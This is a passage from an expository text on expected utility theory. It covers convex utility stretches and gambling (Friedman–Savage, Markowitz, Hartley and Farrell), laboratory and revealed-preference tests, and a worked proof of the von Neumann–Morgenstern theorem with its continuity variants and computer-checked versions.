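The first inequality holds because $\hat u$ is never below $u$, and the second is Jensen's inequality for the concave function $\hat u$. At $w = 60$ the upper limit is 73.3. The gamble between 40 and 100 reaches it because $u$ and $\hat u$ are equal at both amounts.

So a person who can always find a fair gamble behaves as if $\hat u$ were their utility. A sure 60 gives them a utility of 73.3, because they will gamble with it. If they are uninsured against a 10% risk of losing 40, their expected $\hat u$ is 69, which equals $\hat u(53.5)$. They will therefore pay up to 60 − 53.5 = 6.5 for insurance, rather than 8 as before.

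Someone who takes the best fair gamble ends up with 40 or 100 and has no reason to gamble again. At a wealth of 60, the person in the example also refuses any ticket that pays back less than two-thirds of its price on average.

### Markowitz and customary wealth

Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that Friedman and Savage's curve also implies choices that people don't seem to make. In the running example, two people with 70 each, halfway along the convex stretch, would like no fair bet better than a coin toss that leaves one with 40 and the other with 100. Someone with 95 would risk a 1 in 12 chance of losing 55 for an 11 in 12 chance of gaining 5. Someone with 100 would refuse to insure against a 1 in 12 risk of losing 60 at the fair price of 5, because the cover is worth only 4.4 to them. People with less than 40 would never buy an unfair ticket.

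Markowitz proposed a utility curve that depends on how far a person's wealth is from its customary level, according to the abstract of a talk at the Oxford Mathematical Institute. The curve is convex for small gains and concave for large ones, but concave for small losses and convex for large ones. It is also bounded above and below, which keeps expected utility finite even when prizes are unlimited. With this curve, both rich and poor people can buy lottery tickets and insure against moderate losses.

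The axioms hold here too as long as the reference point, customary wealth, stays fixed. If customary wealth later adjusts to actual wealth, the convex stretch moves with it. Someone who wins a prize and gets used to being richer will want to gamble again, unlike the person in the running example. But a curve with so many adjustable bends can fit many patterns of choice. The speaker in Oxford said that one generalisation of Markowitz's curve is too broad to have interesting, verifiable implications, though narrower versions do have them.

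### Saving up instead of gambling

In 1980, Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott raised a different objection, arguing that people who can borrow and lend have no need to gamble, even if their utility has a convex stretch. Suppose the utility in the running example comes from a year's spending, and a person earns 60 a year for three years, with no interest and no preference for spending early. Spending 60 every year gives a total utility of 210. Saving 20 in each of the first two years and spending 100 in the third gives $60 + 60 + 100 = 220$. The best fair gamble, repeated every year, also gives an expected total of 220. At unfair odds the gamble gives less, so saving is better.

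Hartley and Farrell (2002), in *Can expected utility theory explain gambling?*, replied that a non-concave utility can still explain gambling. They found that when the interest rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, people want to gamble unless their income is one of a finite set of values. In the three-year example, 60 is one of these values because spending 100 in one year and 40 in each of the other two averages 60. With an income of 50, the best plan without gambling is to spend 40, 40 and 70, for a total utility of 197.5. Betting 30 of the three-year income of 150 on a fair coin toss raises the expected total utility to 200, since a loss leaves 40 for each year and a win pays for years of 40, 40 and 100.

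A longer horizon weakens the reply. In *Intertemporal Substitution and Gambling for Long-Lived Agents*, Farrell and Hartley (2000) show that, over an infinite horizon and with equal rates, borrowing and lending are at least as good as any fair gamble and better than any unfair one. When the rates differ, some people want to gamble, but never in more than one period. They conclude that this casts considerable doubt on Friedman and Savage's approach, since real gamblers gamble repeatedly.

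According to the 2002 article, persistent gambling can be rational if the borrowing rate is above the person's own discount rate and the lending rate is below it. Such a person loses by either saving up or borrowing, so the reason to gamble can return with each year's income. Hartley and Farrell (2000), in *Can Expected Utility Theory Explain Gambling?*, the working paper behind the article, explain that their model doesn't account for repeated gambling without some market imperfection of this kind.

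These models take the convex stretch as given, but large purchases can create one. *Do consumers gamble to convexify?* describes people who gamble for a chance to buy something that isn't sold in parts. Suppose that spending $c$ on ordinary goods gives a utility of $10\sqrt{c}$, and that a motorbike costs 40 and adds 40 to utility. Someone with 49 is indifferent between buying the bike ($10\sqrt{9} + 40 = 70$) and not buying it ($10\sqrt{49} = 70$). They would do better with a fair gamble that gives a 65% chance of 56 and a 35% chance of 36. With 56 they buy the bike and get a utility of 80, and with 36 they go without and get 60, so their expected utility is 73. Their utility for money has a convex kink at 49, even though their utility from ordinary goods is concave.

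*Gambling, Saving, and Lumpy Liquidity Needs (2021)* provides evidence for this explanation from 1,708 sports bettors in Kampala, Uganda. Bettors' target payouts were related to expenses they expected, and winnings disproportionately raised spending on large, indivisible items. A randomly assigned savings treatment reduced demand for betting, as Bailey, Olson and Wonnacott's argument predicts, because saving is a substitute for gambling. This result also suggests that at least part of the convexity comes from people's circumstances, such as poor access to savings, and could disappear when these improve.

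### Bets in the laboratory

Monti, Grant and Osherson (2005) tested concavity with small and moderate bets in *A note on concave utility functions*. They used choices at a single level of wealth, which avoids the dispute over Rabin's claims about people at every level of wealth.

Suppose you are indifferent to a coin toss in which you gain 20 dollars or lose 10. Gaining 20 then raises your utility by as much as losing 10 lowers it. If your utility curve is concave, gaining 10 raises your utility by at least half as much as gaining 20, and so by at least half as much as losing 10 lowers it. You should therefore accept a bet to win or lose 10 whenever your chance of winning is above 2/3. More generally, suppose a person with a concave curve is indifferent to a coin toss with a gain $g$ and a smaller loss $l$. This person accepts a bet to win or lose $l$ at any chance of winning above $g/(g+l)$,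 and refuses a bet to win or lose $g$ at any chance below it.

Monti and colleagues asked 51 undergraduates at Rice and Princeton about hypothetical bets with stakes of 10, 200 and 1,100 dollars. For each stake, the students named the smallest gain for which they would risk losing it on a coin toss, and the largest loss they would risk on a coin toss to win it. For 1,100 dollars, the median answers were a gain of 3,500 and a loss of 255. Someone with a concave utility could not give both answers, because they would have to both accept and refuse a bet to win or lose 1,100 dollars when the chance of winning is between 76% and 81%. For at least one stake, 46 of the 51 students gave a pair of answers that no concave utility allows.

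For each stake, the students then stated the lowest chance of winning at which they would accept an even bet. On average they asked for 59% at 10 dollars, 74% at 200 and 84% at 1,100. Monti and colleagues compared these answers with three kinds of curve. The first is concave for gains and convex for losses, as in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. The second is convex for gains and concave for losses, which Monti and colleagues associate with Friedman and Savage. The third is concave everywhere.

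| Stake (dollars) | Students compared | Concave for gains, convex for losses | Convex for gains, concave for losses | Concave everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 46 | 27 | 16 | 6 |
| 200 | 48 | 17 | 24 | 3 |
| 1,100 | 50 | 10 | 34 | 1 |

A student could fit more than one pattern or none. The table probably understates how many students had roughly concave curves, because a careless answer at an earlier stage could create an impossible pair of answers, after which no chance of winning would count as concave. Carelessness doesn't easily explain why the most common pattern changed with the stake, but Monti and colleagues note that the order of the questions might, since the stakes always rose from 10 to 1,100. They also warn that students might answer differently with real money.

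Markowitz's curve predicts the opposite change. It is convex for small gains and concave for large ones, while the students' answers fit a concave curve for gains at small stakes and a convex one at large stakes. The theory of disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of expectations, does not reconcile the answers with a concave curve either. Monti and colleagues show that a disappointment-averse person with a concave curve should obey the same rule about even bets.

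### A test that allows any increasing curve

Many tests of expected utility assume that $u$ is concave, so a person can fail them just by liking some risks. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, developed a test that can either allow risk seeking or require risk aversion. An earlier version (2017) applies it to an experiment by Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv with 93 Berkeley undergraduates. Each student made 50 choices, each time dividing a budget between a security that paid a token in state 1 and one that paid a token in state 2, at prices that changed from choice to choice. The two states were equally likely for 47 students and had chances of 1/3 and 2/3 for the other 46.

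A budget contains infinitely many combinations of the two securities, and the chosen one must be at least as good as all of them. Polisson and colleagues reduce this to a finite number of comparisons. Suppose a student chose 2 and 5 tokens from one budget, 6 and 1 from another, and 4 and 3 from a third. The amounts chosen, together with 0, are the whole numbers from 0 to 6. The student passes the test if there are seven increasing utilities, one for each amount, that make each choice the best affordable combination of these amounts.

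This is enough because the utility can stay flat between the listed amounts and jump at each of them. If we round both amounts in any affordable combination down to listed ones, its utility doesn't change and it is still affordable, so it can't be better than the student's choice. Polisson and colleagues then replace the jumping function with a continuous, strictly increasing one. For the three choices above, they give the utilities 0, 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The steps between them are 1, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so this curve is convex at the bottom and concave above.

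Only 2 of the 93 students fit expected utility exactly, and only 16 fit any utility function at all. Polisson and colleagues therefore also allow for mistakes by requiring only that each choice be at least as good as every combination costing up to 90% of the budget. At this tolerance, 75 students fit some utility function and 48 fit expected utility. Simulated students who choose at random almost never pass, so luck doesn't explain these results.

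Expected utility fit the choices of 30 of 47 students when the states were equally likely and 18 of 46 when they weren't. With unequal chances, 33 of the 46 fit *rank-dependent utility*, which keeps a utility curve but lets a person distort probabilities according to how good each outcome is compared with the others. Expected utility is a special case of this model, so for 15 students a distortion of probabilities explained choices that no increasing utility curve could explain alone, even one with a convex stretch like Friedman and Savage's.

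The 48 who passed may still violate the axioms when choosing between lotteries. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2016), in *What Are Asset Demand Tests of Expected Utility Really Testing?*, give conditions under which portfolio choices with fixed probabilities fit expected utility, with a utility curve that may have both concave and convex regions. They point out that such choices don't show how a person compares lotteries with different state probabilities. For example, someone who ranks prospects by expected utility multiplied by the probability of state 1 would pass the test, because the extra factor changes no choice while the probabilities are fixed. But if two states swap both payoffs and probabilities, this person may rank the result differently, even though it is the same lottery.

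### Why budgets can hide a convex stretch

Portfolio experiments have another limitation as evidence about the shape of the utility curve. A student's choice from a straight budget line shows only that the chosen combination is at least as good for the student as the others on the line. The student may like some of the others just as much.

Suppose the person in the running example has 120 to spend on tokens for two equally likely states, at a price of 1 each. Their best choice is 40 in one state and 80 in the other, which they prefer to 60 in both. But a person with the concave cover $\hat u$ is indifferent between the two, so an observer can explain the choice with a utility that has no convex stretch. Unequal prices don't always distinguish $u$ from $\hat u$. With 140 to spend, and one token costing more than the other but less than twice as much, someone with either utility buys 40 of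 the more expensive token and spends the rest on the cheaper one.

Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, study when data can show that a person's preference is not convex. A preference is convex if, whenever two options are equally good, any option between them is at least as good as both. Despite the name, such a preference goes with a *concave* $u$ under expected utility with two equally likely states. They write that, as is well known, choices from linear budgets that fit some increasing preference also fit an increasing preference that is convex. They extend this result to budgets under some kinds of nonlinear pricing, even with infinitely many observations.

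Choices from other menus can show a convex stretch directly. If the person in the running example can choose between 60 in both states and a prospect of 39 in one state and 79 in the other, they take the second, which has an expected utility of about 71.4. Nobody with an increasing concave curve would do that, because the second option's average payout is only 59. Quah and Tang also give an efficient way to check whether a finite set of choices from such menus fits a convex preference.

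*Non-Diversified Portfolios with Subjective Expected Utility (2023)* studies investors who put all their money into one asset and may each have their own beliefs about the probabilities. If a finite set of such choices fits a strictly risk-averse investor, it also fits risk-neutral and risk-seeking investors with the same beliefs. This is because a risk-averse investor gives up diversification only when one asset has the higher expected return for its price, and a risk-neutral or mildly risk-seeking investor will then choose that asset too.

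An observer who assumes expected utility can sometimes tell from choices on straight budgets that $u$ is not concave. Polisson and colleagues describe someone with the utility function $(y-4)^3$, which is concave below 4 and convex above. The two states are equally likely. With 1 to spend at prices of 1 and 1.5, this person buys about 0.83 of the cheaper security and 0.11 of the other. With 64 to spend at equal prices, they put everything into one security. No concave $u$ fits both choices, because the second would require $u$ to be linear from 0 to 64, and someone with a linear $u$ would have bought only the cheaper security in the first.

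## How is the theorem proved for lotteries with finitely many prizes?

The hard half of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem constructs the utility curve from preferences that satisfy the three axioms, instead of deriving preferences from a given curve. To measure how good a lottery is, we pick two other lotteries, one better than the other, and consider gambles that give the better one with some probability and the worse one otherwise. The measure is the probability at which the person likes the gamble exactly as much as the original lottery.

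For this to work, such a probability must exist and be unique, and the probability for a mixture of lotteries must be the average of their probabilities, weighted as in the mixture. The proof below follows Fishburn, who uses Jensen's axioms.

### Five lemmas about mixtures

*More weight on the better lottery is better.* If $p \succ q$ and $a > c$, then $ap + (1-a)q \succ cp + (1-c)q$.

Write $m$ for the mixture with the smaller weight, $cp + (1-c)q$. We first need $p \succ m$. If $c = 0$, then $m$ is just $q$. If $c$ is positive, mix both sides of $p \succ q$ with $p$, giving this third lottery weight $c$. The left side is still $p$ and the right side is $m$, so independence gives $p \succ m$. That settles the case $a = 1$. For smaller $a$, the mixture with the larger weight is also a mixture of $p$ and $m$:

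$$ap + (1-a)q = \frac{a-c}{1-c}\,p + \frac{1-a}{1-c}\,m.$$

Mixing both sides of $p \succ m$ with $m$ shows that this is better than $m$. The lemma uses only independence.

If the lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ satisfy $p \succsim q \succsim r$ and $p \succ r$, there is exactly one probability $t$ such that $q \sim tp + (1-t)r$.

At most one weight can match $q$, because if two did, weak order would make their mixtures equally good, which the previous lemma rules out. To show that one exists, take $t = 1$ if $q \sim p$ and $t = 0$ if $q \sim r$. The remaining case is $p \succ q \succ r$. Let $m_a$ be the mixture $ap + (1-a)r$. By the Archimedean axiom, $m_a$ is better than $q$ for some $a$ below 1 and worse than $q$ for some $a$ above 0. If $m_a$ is better than $q$, it stays better as $a$ rises, and if it is worse, it stays worse as $a$ falls. So the weights where $m_a$ is worse than $q$ form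 a lower range, the weights where it is better form an upper range, and the two ranges meet at a single number $t$ strictly between 0 and 1.

It remains to show that $m_t$ matches $q$:

- Suppose $m_t \succ q$. Since $q \succ r$, the Archimedean axiom gives a number $c$ below 1 such that $c\,m_t + (1-c)r \succ q$. But this mixture is $m_{ct}$, and $ct$ is below $t$, so it should be worse than $q$.
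- Suppose $q \succ m_t$. Since $p \succ q$, the axiom gives a $c$ above 0 such that $q \succ cp + (1-c)m_t$. This mixture gives $p$ a weight of $t + c(1-t)$, which is above $t$, so it should be better than $q$.

Both cases are impossible, so $m_t \sim q$. This lemma uses all three axioms and the fact that the real numbers between 0 and 1 have no gaps. Without that fact, the two ranges might not meet at a number.

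*Improving both parts of a mixture improves the mixture.* If $p \succ q$ and $r \succ s$, then $ap + (1-a)r \succ aq + (1-a)s$ for $a$ strictly between 0 and 1. By independence, replacing $p$ with $q$ makes the mixture worse, and then replacing $r$ with $s$ makes it worse again. The result follows because weak order makes strict preference transitive.

*A mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either one.* If $p \sim q$ and $m = ap + (1-a)q$, then $m \sim p$. Suppose instead that $p \succ m$. Then $q \succ m$ by weak order. Combining the two preferences gives $ap + (1-a)q \succ am + (1-a)m$, which reduces to $m \succ m$, a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if $m \succ p$.

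*Equally good lotteries are interchangeable.* If $p \sim q$, then $ap + (1-a)r \sim aq + (1-a)r$.

If $r$ is as good as $p$ and $q$, both mixtures are as good as $r$ by the previous lemma. So suppose $p \succ r$, and suppose the mixture containing $q$ were better than the one containing $p$. The mixture containing $p$ is better than $r$, so it lies between $r$ and the mixture containing $q$, and has a matching probability $c$ strictly between 0 and 1:

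$$ap + (1-a)r \;\sim\; c\,[aq + (1-a)r] + (1-c)r \;=\; ca\,q + (1-ca)r.$$

But $q \succ cq + (1-c)r$, because $q \succ r$. Since $p \sim q$, we also have $p \succ cq + (1-c)r$. Mixing both sides with $r$ gives, by independence,

$$ap + (1-a)r \;\succ\; a\,[cq + (1-c)r] + (1-a)r \;=\; ca\,q + (1-ca)r,$$

which contradicts the match. Swapping $p$ and $q$ rules out the opposite preference, and a similar argument covers the case $r \succ p$.

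This lemma resembles Jensen's independence axiom but doesn't follow from that axiom and weak order alone. Suppose the only prizes are 0, 60 and 100, and someone prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of 100. If two lotteries have the same positive chance of 100, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of 60. If neither can pay 100, the person is indifferent. These preferences satisfy weak order and independence, but they violate the lemma because the person is indifferent between a sure 60 and a sure 0 while preferring a coin toss between 60 and 100 to one between 0 and 100. Only the Archimedean axiom excludes these preferences, because any mixture of the first coin toss with a sure 0 has less than a 50% chance of 100 and so is worse than the second coin toss.

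### Utility as a probability

If the person is indifferent between all lotteries, any constant $U$ represents the preferences. Otherwise, choose two lotteries with $b \succ w$. For every lottery $r$ between them, let $U(r)$ be its matching probability, so that

$$r \sim U(r)\,b + (1 - U(r))\,w.$$

Then $U(b) = 1$ and $U(w) = 0$.

This $U$ ranks lotteries in order of preference. If $U(r) > U(s)$, the mixture indifferent to $r$ gives $b$ more weight than the mixture indifferent to $s$. The first mixture is therefore better than the second, and $r \succ s$ by weak order. If $U(r) = U(s)$, both lotteries are indifferent to the same mixture, so $r \sim s$.

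It is also affine. Take a mixture $ar + (1-a)s$, which lies between $b$ and $w$ because $r$ and $s$ do. Equally good lotteries are interchangeable, so we can replace $r$ and $s$ with their matches:

$$ar + (1-a)s \;\sim\; a\,[U(r)b + (1-U(r))w] + (1-a)\,[U(s)b + (1-U(s))w].$$

The right side mixes $b$ and $w$, with weight $aU(r) + (1-a)U(s)$ on $b$. The mixture on the left has only one matching probability, so this weight must equal $U(ar + (1-a)s)$. The averaging rule in expected utility therefore follows from the last lemma.

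### Lotteries outside the interval

If money runs from 0 to 100 and the person prefers more to less, a sure 100 and a sure 0 can serve as $b$ and $w$. Every simple lottery then lies between them, and the construction is complete. If there is no largest or smallest amount, some lotteries may be better than $b$ or worse than $w$, and $U$ must be extended to cover them.

If $r \succ b$, then $b$ lies between $r$ and $w$, so $b \sim cr + (1-c)w$ for some $c$. Since $U$ must be affine, $1 = c\,U(r)$, so $U(r) = 1/c$. If $w \succ r$, then $w \sim ab + (1-a)r$ for some $a$, and the same reasoning gives $U(r) = -a/(1-a)$. Suppose the curve in the running example continues beyond 100 with a slope of 0.25. The person is then indifferent between a sure 100 and a 10 in 11 chance of 140 and nothing otherwise, so $U(140) = 1.1$.

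We still have to check that these values rank and average correctly. Fishburn takes any two lotteries $p$ and $q$. Because preference is a weak order, $b$, $w$, $p$ and $q$ include a best and a worst, and all four lie in the interval between those two. The earlier construction gives an affine utility on that interval, and we can rescale it so that $b$ gets 1 and $w$ gets 0. Every utility built this way satisfies the equations above, so any two of them agree wherever their intervals overlap. Each lottery therefore has a single value. Since any two lotteries lie together in one of the intervals, $U$ ranks and averages them correctly.

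Nothing in this argument stops $U$ from growing without limit as the prizes grow.

### Uniqueness

Suppose $V$ is another affine function that represents the same preferences. Applying $V$ to the match for a lottery $r$ between $b$ and $w$ gives

$$V(r) = U(r)\,V(b) + (1-U(r))\,V(w) = [V(b) - V(w)]\,U(r) + V(w).$$

So $V = \alpha U + \beta$ for some numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with $\alpha > 0$ because $b \succ w$. For a lottery outside the interval, applying $V$ to the equation that defines its utility gives the same formula. An economist can therefore choose only two utility values freely.

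### From $U$ to a sum over prizes

Let $u(x)$ be the value of $U$ at the sure amount $x$. The expected utility formula follows by induction on the number of prizes. With one prize it is the definition of $u$. Now suppose the formula holds for lotteries with $n - 1$ prizes, and let $p$ have $n$. Take out one prize $y$. What remains is a lottery $p'$ that pays each other prize $x$ with probability $p(x)/(1-p(y))$, and $p$ is the mixture of a sure $y$ and $p'$ with weights $p(y)$ and $1 - p(y)$. Therefore

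$$U(p) = p(y)\,u(y) + (1-p(y))\sum_{x \neq y} \frac{p(x)}{1-p(y)}\,u(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x).$$

Suppose a lottery $p$ pays 40 with probability 0.5, 60 with probability 0.3 and 80 with probability 0.2, and set $u(0) = 0$ and $u(100) = 1$. If the prize is not 80, it is 40 with probability 5/8 and 60 with probability 3/8, and a lottery with these probabilities has utility 0.6375. Since $u(80) = 0.85$, the utility of $p$ is $U(p) = 0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.8 \times 0.6375 = 0.68$. The person is indifferent between $p$ and a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.68 and 0 otherwise.

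The induction requires only that the set of lotteries contains every sure amount and every mixture of two of its members. The affine $U$ also exists for lotteries with infinitely many prizes, but removing their prizes one at a time never finishes, so writing $U$ as an expected value requires further conditions.

### What the proof never uses

Each step of the proof compares or mixes lotteries, and the only quantities in the lemmas are probabilities. The proof would still hold if we replaced the amounts of money with arbitrary names. It doesn't use the fact that 60 is more than 40, halfway between 40 and 80, or close to 59.99.

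The proof uses no distances between prizes, so it allows a utility for money with convex stretches or jumps. On a convex stretch, equal steps in money bring growing steps in utility. At a jump, two amounts can be as close as we like and still differ in utility by a fixed gap. Suppose Bernoulli's prisoner is indifferent between 3,999 ducats and a 30% chance of some large fortune, and between 4,000 ducats and a 90% chance of it. The construction assigns the two amounts utilities of 0.3 and 0.9, and no step requires these numbers to be close. The Archimedean axiom does involve small changes, but only in the probabilities used to mix fixed lotteries.

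The proof also never assumes that the person prefers more money to less.

### Measuring a convex stretch

The construction is also a method for measuring someone's utility. Offer the person in the running example a choice between a sure 60 and a chance of 100 with nothing otherwise. If the chance is 65% they take the sure amount, and if it is 75% they gamble. Narrowing the gap leads to 70%, where they are indifferent. Repeating this for other amounts gives the whole table:

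| Sure amount (thousands of dollars) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching chance of 100 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Increase over the previous amount | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The convex stretch appears only when the answers are compared. Going from 40 to 60 adds 0.10 to the matching chance, and going from 60 to 80 adds 0.15. Each answer on its own could come from a risk-averse person, because it is higher than the 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80 that someone who cared only about average payouts would name.

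Using different reference prizes reveals it in one question. If the gamble pays 80 or 40, the matching chance for a sure 60 is

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.60}{0.85 - 0.60} = 0.40,$$

which is below the fair chance of one half. The theorem implies that this answer has to agree with the table, so the question is also a test. If the person names 0.50 instead, their answers violate the axioms.

The direct question is also less sensitive to careless answers. If the person names 0.725 instead of 0.70 for the sure 60 in the table, the increases on both sides become 0.125 and the curve looks straight from 40 to 80. An error of 0.025 is therefore enough to hide the convex stretch in the table, while the direct question requires an error of 0.10. Osborne and Rubinstein's survey also suggests that many people have a preference for certainty that violates independence, and such people may overstate the matching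 chance of any sure amount in the table. An experimenter can check for this by mixing both options with the same chance of nothing, for example by comparing a 50% chance of 60 with a 35% chance of 100. Under independence, someone who is indifferent between a sure 60 and a 70% chance of 100 is also indifferent between these two options.

Economists can also measure utility by asking for certainty equivalents, but some lotteries may have none if $u$ jumps. Matching probabilities exist either way.

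### Herstein and Milnor's mixture spaces

Israel Herstein and John Milnor proved a version of the theorem without prizes in 1953. They start with any set whose elements we can mix, provided the mixing obeys three rules. A mixture with all its weight on $p$ is $p$. Giving $p$ weight $a$ is the same as giving $q$ weight $1-a$. And if we mix $ap + (1-a)q$ with $q$, giving the first weight $c$, we get $cap + (1-ca)q$. Lotteries obey these rules, and so do the points of a triangle if mixing two points means taking a point on the line segment between them.

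The utility is linear in whatever the mixing operation averages. Averaging probabilities leads to expected utility. In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari averaged the prizes instead, pairing the worst results of one lottery with the worst of the other and the best with the best, so that an even mixture of a sure 0 and a sure 100 is a sure 50. The resulting utility is linear in money but can be nonlinear in the probabilities. The utility of a sure amount is therefore a straight line, with no strictly convex stretch.

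Herstein and Milnor use the independence axiom for even mixtures and the closed-set continuity axiom in place of Jensen's two. Fishburn notes that neither independence axiom implies the other, and simple examples show why:

- Someone who is never indifferent between two different lotteries satisfies Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom trivially, however erratic their strict preferences.
- The person who cares about 60 only when 100 is possible satisfies Jensen's axiom and violates Herstein and Milnor's, because a sure 60 and a sure 0 stop being equally good when we mix each evenly with 100.

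Herstein and Milnor compensate with a continuity axiom stronger than the Archimedean axiom. Suppose someone cares only whether the chance of getting 100 is above one half. This person has only two levels of preference, so the Archimedean axiom, which applies to three lotteries in strict order, holds trivially. Their continuity axiom fails because a mixture of 100 and 0 is in the higher level only when the weight on 100 is above one half, and that set of weights isn't closed.

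Fishburn also gives an equivalent set of three axioms that doesn't assume transitivity. First, a lottery ranked strictly between two others is exactly as good as some mixture of them. Second, if $p$ is better than $q$ and at least as good as $r$, it is better than any mixture of $q$ and $r$, and similar rules hold for worse and equally good lotteries. The third is Herstein and Milnor's independence axiom.

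Transitivity of indifference follows from the other conditions. Suppose $p \sim q$ and $q \sim r$ but $p \succ r$, and let $m = \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 r$. By independence, $q \sim r$ gives $m \sim r$, and $p \sim q$ gives $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 r \sim m$. But $p$ is as good as $q$ and better than $r$, so $p$ is better than $m$. Since $r$ is as good as $m$, the mixture $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 r$ must also be better than $m$, which is a contradiction. Someone who rejects transitivity of indifference must therefore reject one of the other conditions too.

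### Indifferent lotteries in place of continuity

Bauch (2026), in *Expected Utility Without Assuming Continuity*, replaces the continuity axiom with a geometric one. With $n + 1$ possible prizes, the lotteries form an $n$-dimensional shape, such as the probability triangle for three prizes. The new axiom requires $n$ equally good lotteries that span a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the whole shape. In a triangle a hyperplane is a line, so two different, equally good lotteries are enough.

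For the prizes 0, 60 and 100, the person in the running example is indifferent between a sure 60 and a 70% chance of 100. The line through these two points has slope 7/3 in the triangle, and every other indifference line has to be parallel to it. For the six amounts in the table above, the axiom requires five equally good lotteries. One suitable set has a utility of 0.60 throughout:

- a sure 40,
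- a 60% chance of 100 with nothing otherwise,
- a 6 in 7 chance of 60 with nothing otherwise,
- a 12 in 17 chance of 80 with nothing otherwise,
- a 4 in 7 chance of 20 with 100 otherwise.

Bauch's *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (2024) proves the theorem in three steps, using a two-way independence axiom under which $p \succsim q$ exactly when $ap + (1-a)r \succsim aq + (1-a)r$.

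1. If some lotteries are equally good, so is every other lottery on the flat surface through them. For mixtures this follows from independence as before. A lottery on the surface that isn't a mixture of the originals becomes one if we mix it with enough of their average, and the two-way axiom lets us undo that mixing.
2. Surfaces of equally good lotteries are parallel. Suppose $p \sim p'$, and let $q'$ be the lottery we reach from $q$ by the same shift in probabilities that leads from $p$ to $p'$. Then $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q'$ and $\tfrac12 p' + \tfrac12 q$ are the same lottery. Independence makes the latter as good as $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q$, so $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q' \sim \tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q$, and undoing the mixture gives $q' \sim q$.
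3. A hyperplane of equally good lotteries therefore passes through every lottery and cuts the shape in two. Unless the person is indifferent to everything, all the lotteries on one side are better and all those on the other side are worse. Neither side includes its boundary, so a small enough change in probabilities never reverses a strict preference. This is a strong form of continuity, and the usual theorem does the rest.

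The proof wouldn't work with Jensen's one-way axiom. The person who cares about 60 only when 100 is possible finds two lotteries in the triangle equally good, a sure 60 and a sure 0. That person's preferences satisfy weak order and Jensen's independence, but no utility function represents them.

Without independence, Bauch's condition is weaker than *solvability*, which requires that whenever a lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. Bauch's condition neither implies the Archimedean axiom nor follows from it. In one of Bauch's examples, a person ranks lotteries by their chance of giving one particular prize and uses the other prizes only to break ties, except that the person is indifferent between all lotteries that give that prize a chance of exactly one half. These preferences satisfy the condition but violate the Archimedean axiom among lotteries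 that give the prize a chance above one half.

Bauch's axiom is attractive because a finite number of answers could confirm it, whereas the Archimedean axiom covers every triple of lotteries. In practice, though, it is hard to tell exact indifference from a slight preference. The theorem also applies only to a finite set of prizes. To cover every simple lottery over a range of money, the condition has to hold for each finite set of amounts. If every set includes 0 and 100, with utilities fixed at 0 and 1, uniqueness ensures that the resulting utilities agree on any amounts the sets share.

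### Computer-checked versions

In 2025 Li published a proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. It covers the existence and uniqueness of the utility function for any non-empty finite set of prizes, and Li leaves infinite sets to future work. Li first sets each prize's utility to the probability of the best prize at which a gamble between the best and worst prizes is as good as that prize. The proof then shows that each lottery is as good as the gamble whose probability of the best prize equals the lottery's expected utility. To find a matching probability, Li takes the lower limit of the weights whose mixtures are better than the target, which is essentially the argument in the second lemma above.

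But Li's continuity axiom is too strong. The Archimedean axiom applies when $p \succ q \succ r$, whereas Li's applies whenever $p \succsim q \succsim r$ and $p \succ r$. This allows $q$ to be $p$ itself, and the axiom then implies that some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $p$. Li also proves from independence that $p$ is better than every such mixture. The axioms are therefore consistent only for someone who is indifferent between all lotteries, and the existence theorem, though validly deduced, covers only that case. Fishburn avoids the problem by requiring strict preferences in the axiom and treating the cases $q \sim p$ and $q \sim r$ separately. The uniqueness theorem need not depend on the axiom, since it starts from two utility functions that already represent the same preferences.

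Parsert and Kaliszyk's 2018 Isabelle proof avoids this problem because its continuity axiom, solvability, assumes that a matching probability exists. Their independence axiom is two-way, which also makes the lemma on interchangeable lotteries much easier to prove. Otherwise their construction is close to Fishburn's. They define the utility of a lottery as its matching probability between a best and a worst prize, treat total indifference as a separate case, and reach the expected value by removing one prize at a time, using a lemma they credit to Manuel Eberl.

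They also checked the easier half of the theorem. Proving that half for Li's axioms would have exposed the error in the continuity axiom, because any ranking with a strict preference violates that axiom. Li's paper includes a check that expected utility rankings satisfy independence, but the printed code has no such check for continuity.

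## What changes when utility jumps at some amount of money?

All three axioms still hold when utility jumps at some amount of money. However, some lotteries then have no certainty equivalent, and the jump violates a stronger condition that several writers have added to the axioms. That condition, the Archimedean axiom and the absence of jumps are all called continuity. Uyanik and Khan (2021) start from this ambiguity in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* and remark that the adjective "continuous" hides many meanings.

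### Three conditions called continuity

- *Continuity in probabilities* is the Archimedean axiom. The prizes stay fixed and only their probabilities vary.
- *Continuity in money* means that $u$ has no jumps. Here the probabilities stay fixed and the amounts vary.
- *Weak continuity* concerns whole distributions, in which prizes and probabilities may vary together. Suppose a sequence of lotteries approaches a limit. If every lottery in the sequence is at least as good as $q$, so is the limit, and if every one is at most as good as $q$, so is the limit.

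In weak continuity, lotteries $p_1, p_2, \dots$ approach $p$ if they converge weakly to it, meaning that for every bounded continuous function $f$ of money, the expected value of $f$ under $p_n$ tends to its expected value under $p$. For example, sure payments of 79.9, 79.99, 79.999 and so on converge weakly to a sure 80, because $f(79.9), f(79.99), \dots$ tends to $f(80)$. "Weak" refers to the type of convergence, which is easy to satisfy. Weak continuity is a strong condition because a person's preferences must be continuous along every sequence that converges in this sense.

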